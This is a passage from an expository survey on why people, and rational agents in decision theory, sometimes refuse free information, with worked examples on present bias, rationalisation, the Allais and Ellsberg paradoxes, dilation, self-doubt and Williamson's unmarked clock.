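The cutoff sometimes has to leave out people who would want the warning. If risks ran only from 0.4 to 0.8, people warned that their risk was above 1/2 would infer an average of 0.65 and indulge anyway. To deter them, the warning has to start at about 0.533, which raises the average to 2/3. People with risks between 0.5 and 0.533 then receive no warning and indulge, although they would prefer to be deterred. Mariotti and colleagues suggest that this may be why alcohol warnings work best when aimed at the most vulnerable groups, such as pregnant women. The method also requires the designer to know how strong people's bias is.

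Turning down information can itself take self-control. In an experiment reported in *Information and Temptation* (2023), participants who were willing to pay more for commitment devices had more difficulty refusing information offered a day later, as measured by how long they deliberated.

Ignorance can also harm the person who chooses it. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, consider people who are unsure how much self-control they will have and can find out for free, though learning takes one period. Someone choosing an education would start university now if she knew she had self-control, and an apprenticeship now if she knew she did not. If she lacks self-control but thinks she probably has it, she may plan to start university next year, make the same plan again next year, and never start university or an apprenticeship. This ignorance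 harms her even from her initial point of view, whereas in Carrillo and Mariotti's model ignorance is beneficial. Christensen and Murooka find that people would not put off free learning if they could commit to their future actions.

### A later self who defends past choices

A person's later self may also choose badly because it wants to justify an earlier decision. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) starts from an example by the economist Richard Thaler. Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. He values the game at $180 and the drive through the snow at −$200, so going would leave him at −$120 and staying home at −$100. He goes anyway, although he would have stayed home if the ticket had been free.

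In this theory, Bob can adopt a different valuation of the game, within plausible limits, to make his past choice look right. If he persuades himself that the game is worth at least 300, buying the ticket and driving through the snow was the best choice under that valuation. He then chooses by a weighted sum of his real payoff and a term that measures how far his actions fall short of the best ones in hindsight under the adopted valuation. If the second term has weight $\gamma$, going gives him $-120(1-\gamma)$ and staying at home gives him −100, so he goes if $\gamma$ exceeds 1/6.

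Rationalising can make useful information worthless. Suppose the chance of a storm was 20% when Bob bought the ticket. A free forecast on the morning of the game would be worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 to somebody who would stay at home in a storm, but nothing to Bob, who will go whatever the forecast.

Information can also have a negative value for someone who rationalises past choices. Eyster and colleagues apply the theory to an investor who commits to the first stage of a project before learning its cost. That cost should not affect how much the investor spends on the second stage. But if the bill is unexpectedly high, the investor exaggerates the project's prospects to justify having started, and then overspends. An investor who foresees this would do better not to look at the bill until after deciding how much to spend on the second stage. Without the bill, starting the project still looks like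 the right choice, so there is nothing to justify. Eyster and colleagues describe this motive for avoiding information but do not model it formally.

The evidence for the theory concerns how past costs affect later choices, not whether people avoid information. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen in which past costs influenced later investment much more when subjects had made the first investment themselves. They also list several studies that found no effect of past costs.

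### Calorie information at lunch

The survey *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a refusal as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. A lunch experiment in Stockholm, reported in *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (Thunström, Nordström and colleagues, 2013), came close to meeting both conditions. The researchers offered 148 people a choice between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with glass noodles. The participants knew that one meal contained 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which.

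The participants first rated how good they expected each meal to taste and chose one. The experimenters then told the 55 people in the control group which meal had more calories. Each of the 93 people in the treatment group had to pick one of two folded sheets, knowing that only one contained this information. Everyone could then switch meals. After lunch, the experimenters weighed the leftovers to estimate how much each person had eaten.

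Of the 93 people, 54 (58%) chose the sheet without the information. Among those who had first chosen the 900-calorie meal, the treatment group ate 676 calories on average and the control group 558.

| People who first chose the 900-calorie meal | Number | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, all informed | 36 | 558 |
| Treatment group | 56 | 676 |
| – chose the information | 27 | 546 |
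| – declined the information | 29 | 798 |

The 118-calorie difference between the two groups is good evidence that leaving the information optional led people to eat more. The larger gap between those who declined the information and those who accepted it is harder to interpret, because people who care less about calories may be both less curious and less inclined to switch.

In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, people avoid information so that a later self will abstain, but here the people who refused the information ate more. Thunström and colleagues propose that people refuse it to reduce guilt. In their model, people feel guilty if they eat more of an unhealthy food than they think they should, but less so if they do not know that it is unhealthy.

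For example, suppose that a dish gives 5 at once and causes a later harm of 2 or 8 with equal probability, and that the diner's bias factor is 0.5. A diner who does not know the harm feels no guilt, eats the dish and expects 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5. An informed diner eats the dish if the harm is 2 and gets 5 − 1 = 4. If the harm is 8, eating would give 5 − 4 = 1, but guilt of 3 lowers this to −2, so the informed diner leaves the dish and gets 0. The informed diner's average is 2, so the information is worth −0.5 to the diner at the table. The diner's earlier self, who counts the harm in full relative to the pleasure, would want the diner to look, because that self expects 1.5 if the diner eats only when the harm is 2 and 0 if the diner always eats.

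Indifference, rather than guilt, may explain why some participants picked the blank sheet. They had already chosen their meals and did not know that they would be able to switch, so the information may have looked almost useless to them.

Evidence that present bias played a part is also weak. Thunström and colleagues estimated each person's bias factor from hypothetical choices between sums of money now and later. The average was close to 1, the value that indicates no bias. Stronger bias was associated with declining the information only when the analysis excluded five people with extreme values.

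## Attitudes to risk and ambiguity that change after a signal

Anna changed her mind about drinking when the pleasure became immediate. A person with no present bias can also want one thing before a signal and another after it, if she does not rank gambles by expected utility. She may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or dislike bets whose probabilities she does not know (ambiguity aversion). In either case, ruling out one possibility can change how she compares the others.

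### The independence axiom

Suppose a gambler prefers gamble B to gamble A. She now has to pick one of them before a die is rolled, and she will play it only if the die comes up six. On any other roll she gets a fixed prize, C, whichever gamble she picked. The *independence axiom* requires her to pick B again, because her choice matters only on a six, and on a six she would rather have B.

An expected-utility maximiser always obeys the independence axiom. Picking A has an expected utility of 1/6 × U(A) + 5/6 × U(C) and picking B has 1/6 × U(B) + 5/6 × U(C), so C doesn't affect the ranking. Conversely, as Wakker (1988) explains in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, someone who obeys the axiom chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, provided that she can compare any two gambles, ranks them transitively, and never lets a sufficiently tiny chance of something bad overturn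 a preference.

Many people break the axiom. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) gives a version with smaller prizes. A person holds one of a hundred tickets and wins the amount shown for it.

| Winning ticket | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
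| 12–100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe. They also prefer L4 to L3, because a 10% chance of $2,000 looks better than an 11% chance of $1,000. But on tickets 1–11, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4. On tickets 12–100, L1 pays the same as L2, and L3 pays the same as L4. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should therefore prefer L3 to L4.

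### How breaking the axiom leads to refusing information

Before someone with these preferences chooses between L1 and L2, a friend offers to tell her whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 whichever she chooses. If it is, she has to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 10/11 chance of $2,000. Suppose she would then take the chance. Accepting the offer would give her the same prize as L2 on every ticket. She prefers L1, which she can still choose if she doesn't know about her ticket, so she refuses the offer.

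If she would take the certain $1,000 instead, she has the same problem with the other pair. She prefers L4 to L3, but looking would lead her to choose L3. Either way, she has a reason to refuse the information in one of the two choices.

Wakker's general argument has the same form. A gambler prefers B to A but, if she must choose before the die is rolled, prefers "A on a six, otherwise C" to "B on a six, otherwise C". If she learns how the die landed before she chooses, she will pick B on a six, so learning the result gives her the compound gamble she likes less. Together with Good's theorem, this implies that, among people who meet the other requirements, exactly those who obey the independence axiom never decline free information. Ye adds the small qualification that someone who is indifferent between the compound gambles, but not between A and B, may be merely indifferent to learning the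 result.

According to Wakker, the argument requires only that the gambler predict that on a six she will pick the gamble she then prefers. She need not approve of that choice. She may well wish she could commit to A in advance, but she has no way to do so. If she could bind herself, or were resolute in Ye's sense, looking would do her no harm.

Wakker must also assume that looking at the information changes nothing else, such as the decision maker's tastes or the effort of thinking the problem through. This makes the argument hard to refute, because a defender can always say that anyone who breaks the axiom cares about something the model left out. Wakker admits that the reasoning may therefore seem circular and suggests that readers may prefer to treat it as a proposal for how decision theory should define its basic terms.

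### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, that permits the Allais preferences. List the possible payoffs of a gamble from worst to best as $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The value of the gamble is

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

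The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting at least that much. The function rises from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$ and describes her attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, each uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. A coin flip that pays $10 or nothing is then worth (1/2)² × 10 = $2.50 to her, even though every dollar is equally useful to her.

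With $r(p)=p^2$, L1 is worth $1,000 and L2 is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = $990.10. L3 is worth $12.10 and L4 is worth $20, so she prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as in the Allais paradox. If she learns that her ticket is one of the first eleven, L2 becomes worth about $1,653 to her, and she takes it over the certain $1,000. Before the signal, she therefore values finding out at the $990.10 that L2 is worth, and she would pay up to $9.90 to keep L1 by not finding out.

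Ye gives an example with three states, in which a cautious gamble and a bold one pay the following amounts.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cautious gamble | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold gamble | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent can find out for free whether state 3 holds. If she does not look, her two options are worth

$$\text{cautious: } 0 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 \times 1 + \left(\tfrac16\right)^2 \times 1 \approx 0.278,$$

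$$\text{bold: } -1 + \left(\tfrac56\right)^2 \times 1 + \left(\tfrac13\right)^2 \times 4 \approx 0.139.$$

She chooses the cautious gamble. If she looks and finds that state 3 holds, both gambles pay 0. If she finds that state 3 does not hold, state 1 has probability 1/3 and state 2 has probability 2/3. The cautious gamble is now worth 1 + (1/3)² × 1 ≈ 1.111 and the bold one is worth −1 + (2/3)² × 5 ≈ 1.222, so she chooses the bold one.

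If she looks, she therefore ends up with the bold gamble's payoffs in every state. Beforehand, she values those payoffs at 0.139 and not looking at 0.278. The free observation is worth −0.139 to her, and she would pay up to 0.139 to avoid it. Someone who maximised expected value would lose nothing by looking, because they would choose the bold gamble either way, since it averages 7/6 against 2/3.

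The switch happens because the agent weighs the bold gamble's loss and gain differently once state 3 is ruled out. Beforehand, the loss of 1 has a weight of 1 − (5/6)² = 11/36 and the gain of 4 has a weight of (1/3)² = 4/36. The loss therefore has almost three times the weight of the gain, although it is only half as likely. After she learns that state 3 does not hold, the weights are 5/9 and 4/9. The probability of the gain has risen from 1/3 to 2/3, and squaring reduces a large probability proportionally less than a small one.

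Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence. In the example, looking makes the agent lose 1 instead of gaining 2 if state 1 holds, and gain 4 instead of 1 if state 2 holds. She is 3 worse off with probability 1/6 and 3 better off with probability 1/3. Such gains always make up for the risk of being misled if the agent maximises expected utility, but they may not if she gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

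The result also depends on how the agent values a gamble that resolves in two steps. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, took Wakker's argument to assume that we can multiply the probabilities and treat the two steps as one. Ye's calculation relies on the same assumption. An agent who worked backwards one step at a time would regard looking as a one-half chance of holding a gamble worth 1.222. She would value that at (1/2)² × 1.222 ≈ 0.306, which is more than 0.278, so she would look. But she would then value the bold gamble at 0.306 if it resolved in two steps and at 0.139 if it resolved in one, although every payoff has the same probability either way.

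### Looking for the sake of accuracy

Buchak suggested that an agent like this may have a practical reason not to look, even though she ought to look if she cares about the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this distinction does not support the intuition that people should want evidence, because an agent who cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs may also do better by not looking.

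Suppose that she gives a claim a probability of 0.65, and that a test will raise this to 0.70 or lower it to 0.60 with equal chance. To score a probability $x$, let $v$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is then

$$-\frac{(v-x)^2}{\max(x,\,1-x)}.$$

Campbell-Moore and Salow use this score because an agent with $r(p)=p^2$ expects to score best by reporting her real probability. The risk-weighted value of her score is −0.455 without the test and −0.470 with it, so she prefers not to take the test. The test has a 15% chance of making her more confident of a false claim and a 30% chance of making her less confident of a true one.

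An agent with no special attitude to risk would take the test, because it would improve her expected score, measured by ordinary squared error, from −0.2275 to −0.225. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such a case exists for every smooth function $r$ that always gives an improvement less weight than its probability. They assume that gathering evidence is epistemically rational when it promotes accurate beliefs. Someone who thinks people have a duty to consider evidence, whatever its likely effect on accuracy, could reject that assumption.

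### A bet on an urn of unknown composition

In the examples so far, the agent knew every probability. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, however, contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose an agent thinks every proportion is possible and judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning. Economists call this the *maxmin* rule because she picks the bet with the highest minimum.

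| The bet wins if the ball is | Lowest probability of winning | Highest probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She would rather bet on red than on black, but she would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". These preferences violate the version of the independence axiom for unknown probabilities, because the second choice differs from the first only in that a yellow ball wins either bet.

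Suppose she has to choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". If she chooses at once, she takes "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3 of the prize. Now suppose she first learns, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet. If it isn't, she switches from black to red, because between 1/3 and 1 of the non-yellow balls are red and between 0 and 2/3 are black. Her plan now wins on yellow or red. Its lowest probability of winning is 1/3, so the information has reduced the value of her plan by 1/3 of the prize.

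"Black or yellow" was attractive because its two parts hedge each other. One fewer black ball means one more yellow ball, so the total is always 60. Once she learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, she loses this hedge.

This can happen even if she knows something about the proportion. Suppose she knows there are between 20 and 40 black balls. If the ball is not yellow, she will still switch to red, which leaves her with a bet on "red or yellow" whose lowest probability of winning is 50/90. Asking then lowers her worst-case expected winnings by 1/9 of the prize. If she is sure there are exactly 30 black balls, all the remaining choices are equally good and asking does not lower her expected winnings.

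### Evidence that widens a range of probabilities

A yes answer to the question about the yellow ball settled the bet, but some evidence makes an agent less certain whatever the result. *Dilation* occurs when an event's range of probabilities widens after every possible result of an observation, with each new range containing the old one.

Wheeler's example, which goes back to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, combines a fair coin with the next football World Cup. Somebody has so little idea of Germany's chances that the probability of a German win could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Let a "match" mean that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or that Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. If the probability that Germany wins is $g$, the probability of a match is

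$$\tfrac12 g + \tfrac12(1-g) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $g$ is. But once the coin lands heads, a match occurs only if Germany wins, so its probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If the coin lands tails, a match occurs only if Germany does not win, and the range is again 0.1 to 0.9.

This person is now offered a bet that pays €1 on a match and loses €1 otherwise, but can pay €0.50 to get out of it. Before the coin lands, the bet is worth exactly 0, so a maxmin agent accepts it. After either result, its worst expected payoff is 0.1 − 0.9 = −€0.80, so the agent pays the €0.50. Looking at the coin has therefore replaced a bet worth 0 with a certain loss of €0.50.

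Good's theorem relies on posteriors averaging back to the prior, and they still do for each value of $g$ separately. Someone with $g = 0.9$ moves from 0.5 to 0.9 after heads and to 0.1 after tails. But the maxmin agent uses $g = 0.1$ after heads and $g = 0.9$ after tails, because those are the worst cases for the bet. No single value of $g$ would justify getting out after both results.

### An experiment with two urns

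Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people give up money to avoid dilation. Their 115 participants in Heidelberg learned that each of two urns contained 21 balls. Five were green and numbered 1, and five were blue and numbered 2. The other eleven were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in unknown proportions.

1. For one urn, the participants chose between a bet that paid €10 on a 1 or 2 and a bet that paid €10 on a 3 or 4. Either bet paid €4 if it lost. Nobody knew the colour of the ball.
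2. For the other urn, the experimenters drew a ball and announced its colour but not its number. The participants then chose between the same two bets, each of which now paid €0.50 more whether it won or lost.
3. Finally, the participants chose which of their two bets to keep.

If the agent doesn't know the colour, the probability of a 1 or 2 is known to be 10/21, and that of a 3 or 4 is 11/21. If the agent knows the colour, the probability of a 1 or 2 could be anywhere from 5/16 to 1, and that of a 3 or 4 anywhere from 0 to 11/16. Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate that a maxmin agent who thinks there are between four and seven green 3s would want a bonus of at least €0.48 to accept the bet with the colour revealed.

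In the third choice, 61.7% of participants kept the bet without the colour and so gave up the €0.50. Two further choices, similar to Ellsberg's, measured each person's attitude to ambiguity. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Participants | Gave up €0.50 to keep the bet without the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 (54%) |
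| Seeking | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| All | 115 | 71 (62%) |

Ambiguity-averse people were clearly more likely to give up the money, as the theory predicts. But more than half of the ambiguity-neutral people also gave it up, although they had no reason to under the theory, and they made up about half of everyone who avoided the information. Either the two extra choices measured attitudes to ambiguity poorly or something else also made the bet with the colour unattractive. Kops and Pasichnichenko asked participants to estimate the number of green balls in each urn and found no significant difference that could explain the preference.

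Nobody in the experiment actually refused information, either, because everyone had already heard the colour of the ball from the second urn by the third choice. The participants preferred a bet with known odds to one whose odds had become unknown, which is close to Ellsberg's original choice. It is an inference that they would also have refused to hear the colour.

Giving up the €0.50 bonus to avoid hearing the colour makes sense only for someone who judges the bet by how it will look after the announcement. Someone who judged whole plans in advance, like the bettor with the yellow ball, could lose at most the difference between an 11 in 21 chance and a 10 in 21 chance by hearing the colour, which is worth about €0.29. This may be why avoidance had little to do with changing bets. Among those who gave up the money, 39.4% had chosen differently in the two urns, against 29.5% of the others,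 and the difference was not statistically significant.

The published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), confirms the link with ambiguity aversion and reports that neither a dislike of complexity nor doubts about the reliability of the information could reproduce the results.

### Whether avoidance counts against these theories

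Wakker thinks a rational decision maker should always welcome free information, so he counts the result in favour of the independence axiom. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue similarly in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's preferences should not be treated as rational, because they make people averse to information, which most economists would consider absurd or irrational. On this view, Ellsberg's choices may be mistakes, and a theory of rationality should not accommodate them.

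Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the strange behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. Once the bettor in the urn example learns that the ball is not yellow, she could stay with black as planned. The information would then do her no harm, but she would be betting on a colour that might have no chance when red is certain to have at least 1 in 3. If she always considers only what can still happen, she switches to red and so has a reason to avoid the information. She can avoid both problems only by giving up Ellsberg's preferences.

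Refusing the information is sensible for somebody who knows that she will switch. The disagreement is about whether a possibility that she has ruled out, such as a yellow ball or the third state in Ye's example, should have affected her ranking of the others. Critics who say that it should not have are defending the independence axiom, and they need a reason other than the refusal to persuade someone who already rejects the axiom.

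Buchak accepts that avoiding evidence is sometimes rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if it is rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, avoiding evidence can be rational too, even for someone who wants only accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept avoidance or reject that attitude to risk.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, look for a middle position for agents whose beliefs are a set of probabilities. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but their arrangement is unknown. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin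 agent would then decline the bet and get nothing, so she would pay up to 1 not to learn.

Bradley and Steele replace the maxmin rule with one that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. After the agent learns which urn it is, this rule lets her bet or decline, and she cannot tell in advance which she will do. If all the black marbles are in the first urn, the expected result of learning depends on in which cases she bets.

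| After learning which urn it is, she bets | Expected result if all the black marbles are in the first urn |
|---|---|
| only if it is the first urn | 1.5 |
| in both cases | 1 |
| in neither case | 0 |
| only if it is the second urn | −0.5 |

Not learning is worth 1. Bradley and Steele's rule would exclude learning only if even the best result of learning were worth less than 1 under every probability in the set. This can never happen, because for each probability in the set, the later choices that the rule permits include the ones that are best under that probability, and by Good's theorem those do at least as well as not learning. The rule therefore never requires a decision maker to refuse free evidence. But since the worst result of learning is below 1, the rule does not require her to learn either, and it even allows her to pay a little to stay ignorant.

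Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible decision rule for agents with a set of probabilities can make paying to avoid free evidence always irrational, so they keep only the weaker principle that it is never required. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, tries another way to save the intuition that free evidence is worth having. Good's theorem fails for these agents, but Molinari shows that rational ones still defer to their better-informed selves.

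A drawback of Bradley and Steele's rule is that it ranks fewer options. In Ellsberg's urn, it permits a bet on "black or yellow", but it also permits a bet on "red or yellow", which is better if there are fewer than 30 black balls. Someone who thinks that Ellsberg's preference is only permissible can accept this, but anyone who thinks that the unknown odds of "red or yellow" are a reason to choose "black or yellow" needs a stronger rule, such as maxmin, and will sometimes have to refuse free information.

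## Doubt about the beliefs one will hold after looking

Wakker and others criticise the rivals of expected-utility theory because they sometimes require people to refuse free information. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth replies that expected-utility theory can require this too. Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will conditionalise, but even someone who always reasons flawlessly may not be certain of that.

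Suppose the manager of the pump thinks there is a 10% chance that she will overreact if the weak sensor raises an alarm. The evidence would support a belief of 0.5, at which she wants to leave the pump alone. If she overreacts, her belief will jump to 0.9 and she will pay for a repair that costs 10 more than doing nothing. An alarm has probability 1/2, so the weak signal is worth −(1/2 × 0.1 × 10) = −0.5 to her. Unlike the manager who mistook the weak sensor for the strong one, she suspects she may make an error, so she has a reason to refuse the signal.

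### Betting on a coin

In Neth's first example, somebody will flip a fair coin twice. A bettor can bet on either side for the second flip, winning 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong, or decline to bet. She may watch the first flip before she decides. The first flip has no bearing on the second, so she should decline whatever she sees.

But she thinks there is some probability $\varepsilon$ that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin that has just landed heads is due to land tails. If she does, she will be 90% confident of the opposite side, expect to gain 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and bet. By her present beliefs, that bet is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Watching the first flip is therefore worth $-\varepsilon/2$, which is negative for any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

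In the second example, the first flip is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after one flip the probability that the next will land the same way is 2/3. The bettor can make a small bet, which wins or loses 1, or a large one, which wins 2 or loses 10. If she reasons correctly, she will make the small bet on the side she has just seen, which is worth 1/3. If she overrates the evidence, she will make the large bet, which is worth 4/3 − 10/3 = −2. (Neth supposes that she becomes 90% confident, but the two bets tie at that point, so she has to become slightly more confident than that.) Watching the first flip is worth

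$$\tfrac13(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon = \tfrac13 - \tfrac73\varepsilon.$$

The 1/3 is the value of the information under the best policy, and 7/3 is her loss from making the large bet instead of the small one. She should refuse to watch if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. At a 5% chance of overrating the evidence, watching is worth 0.22.

### Reasons for doubting oneself

A person can believe that she should conditionalise and still doubt that she will. Neth points out that a runner can likewise plan to finish a 10-kilometre race and still think she might not make it.

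A conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities that the agent holds now. The axioms of probability do not guarantee that the agent will adopt that ratio as its new belief when it learns the evidence, and whether it will is an empirical matter. Ramsey noted that learning a fact might, for psychological reasons, change a person's whole system of beliefs. A stroke could also prevent anybody from conditionalising, and Neth thinks that rationality cannot require people to be certain that they won't have one. The same is true of malfunctions in any physical agent, including an AI system.

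Psychologists have also found that people often depart from conditionalisation, for example by ignoring how rare something is when they judge the evidence for it. Someone who knows this should suspect that she does it too.

An agent that is certain it will judge its evidence correctly can never lose that certainty by conditionalising, because conditionalising cannot raise a probability from zero. It would remain certain even after learning that it had taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy.

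Not everyone agrees that conditionalisation is always the right rule. Igor Douven argues that a rival rule, which gives extra probability to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, sometimes leads to the truth faster. Someone who is sure that she will reason well, but not sure which rule that requires, also gives some probability to not conditionalising.

### How much doubt is enough

Neth proves that if an agent has any doubt that it will conditionalise, it must refuse free information for some decision. The proof constructs a bet that only the mistaken later self would accept. Suppose a bettor now assigns a claim a probability of 0.50 given certain evidence, but might move to 0.51 on seeing that evidence. We offer her a bet, valid only if the evidence turns up, that wins 99 if the claim is true and loses 101 if it is false. Given the evidence, the bet has an expected value of −1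 by her current probabilities and +1 by those of her mistaken later self. She would decline it now, so the only difference looking could make is to lead her to accept a bet she currently expects to lose money on.

The loss from looking may be tiny. If she gives the mistake a probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.001 on a bet with about 100 at stake. When evidence is useful, as in the second coin example, a little doubt usually reduces its value without making it negative.

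Neth assumes that payoffs of every size are possible and that the agent's errors are unrelated to the truth. The second assumption excludes a clairvoyant, who might do better by departing from conditionalisation. Without clairvoyance, doubt about the beliefs one will hold after looking can never make information more valuable.

Neth also uses doubt to explain why people turn down information in ordinary life. A patient may refuse a blood test because she fears she would see a worrying trend in a marker that has risen within the normal range and ask for unnecessary tests. Lecturers grade papers without names so that they do not give too much weight to a student's earlier A. Some investors avoid checking their shares every day because they would read too much into small movements. Neth admits having no conclusive argument for this explanation, and a patient who simply dreads bad news would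 also refuse the test.

Neth's argument less clearly helps the rivals of expected-utility theory. The bettor refuses to watch the coin because she expects to make a mistake, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information even when she is sure that her later self will make no mistake by her own standards. Wakker could therefore limit the objection to people who are certain that they will respond rationally. Ye already restricts the principle that free evidence is worth having to such people, which excludes Neth's agents.

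### A clock without markings

An agent who is certain that she will conditionalise can still lose by looking if she cannot tell exactly what she has learned. Ahmed and Salow make this point with Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock. In Ye's smaller version, the clock has a single hand that is equally likely to point in any of four directions, 1 to 4. A glance from a distance rules out only the direction opposite the true one.

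The agent can bet that the hand points to an even number or an odd one. Either bet pays 0.4 if it wins and loses 0.6 otherwise. Without looking, each is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so she takes neither. Now suppose she looks and the hand points to 1. The directions 4, 1 and 2 remain possible, and two of them are even. The bet on even seems worth 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07, so she takes it and loses 0.6.

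| True direction | Still possible after a glance | Her belief that it is even | Bet she takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 2 | 2/3 | Even | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | Odd | −0.6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2/3 | Even | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 1 | 1/3 | Odd | −0.6 |

She can work out this table before she looks, so she knows that a free glance will cost her 0.6.

She cannot work out that she should bet on odd by reasoning backwards from the directions left open. Those directions are 4, 1 and 2 only when the hand points to 1, but to use this fact she has to know that those three are exactly the directions she has not ruled out. She does not know this, because for all she knows the hand points to 2, and in that case she would have ruled out 4 instead of 3.

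The later beliefs of the agent with the clock average to her present ones. Half the time she will be 2/3 confident that the number is even and half the time 1/3 confident, which averages to 1/2. Good's theorem therefore requires more than a correct average. When the strong sensor raised an alarm, 90 pumps out of 100 were damaged, so the manager could trust her belief of 0.9. But whenever the agent with the clock is 2/3 confident that the number is even, it is odd.

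*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) reports that Kevin Dorst and colleagues have found the exact condition, which they call Total Trust. It applies to any quantity, such as next May's rainfall in Santiago, and any threshold, such as 5 millimetres. On the supposition that her later self will expect at least 5 millimetres, the agent must now expect at least 5 millimetres too.

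Whether glancing at the clock does harm depends on the decision. If the two bets were on "1 or 2" and "3 or 4", the agent would always become 2/3 confident of the right pair and win 0.4. On a clock with twelve positions, Pettigrew recommends looking before a bet on which half of the dial the hand is in, but not before a bet on whether its position is odd or even.

### Objections to the clock

Many people would insist that we always know what our evidence is, so the case must misdescribe what a glance tells the agent. Ahmed and Salow reply that their description is also natural, that the two intuitions conflict, and that they don't need to settle which is right. If Good's theorem depends on a disputed claim about imprecise vision, it is not the platitude it seems to be.

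It may also seem strange that she can act on beliefs she cannot identify. Ahmed and Salow answer with an example from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A dog following its quarry comes to three paths, smells nothing on two of them, and sets off down the third. We want to call this rational, although the dog does not know it has any beliefs.

They also describe a version in which the agent does know what she will prefer. When the hand points to an odd number, she sees it for slightly longer, which is enough to be certain of its position, but she cannot detect the extra time. She will therefore favour odd wherever the hand points. She wins 0.4 half the time and loses 0.6 half the time, so looking is worth −0.1.

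Another objection is that a glance would favour the central position. With the hand at 1, she might become 80% confident of 1 and only 10% confident of each neighbour. She would then bet on odd and win, and Ahmed and Salow accept that she should look. But if each neighbour gets more than 25%, looking is still a bad idea for some payoffs. Suppose she gives 40% to the true direction and 30% to each neighbour. She is then 60% confident of the wrong answer, so a bet on it that wins 0.45 or loses 0.55 seems favourable to her, and she is certain to lose.

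Ahmed and Salow suggest that this could come about if someone who guessed the position repeatedly were right one time in three and never more than one position out. They also sketch a model of the eye that would produce such beliefs. They offer no evidence that human eyes work this way, but they only need the case to be possible.

### People who do not notice what is missing

Careless reasoning can produce the same pattern as poor eyesight. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) models people who take messages at face value, forget things, ignore unpleasant news or fail to notice that nothing has happened.

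One of the numerical examples can describe an investor who receives two reports on a project. He remembers good reports and forgets bad ones, without noticing that he has forgotten anything. Both reports are good with probability 3/7, only the first with probability 2/7, and only the second with probability 2/7. The project earns 1 if both are good and loses 1 otherwise.

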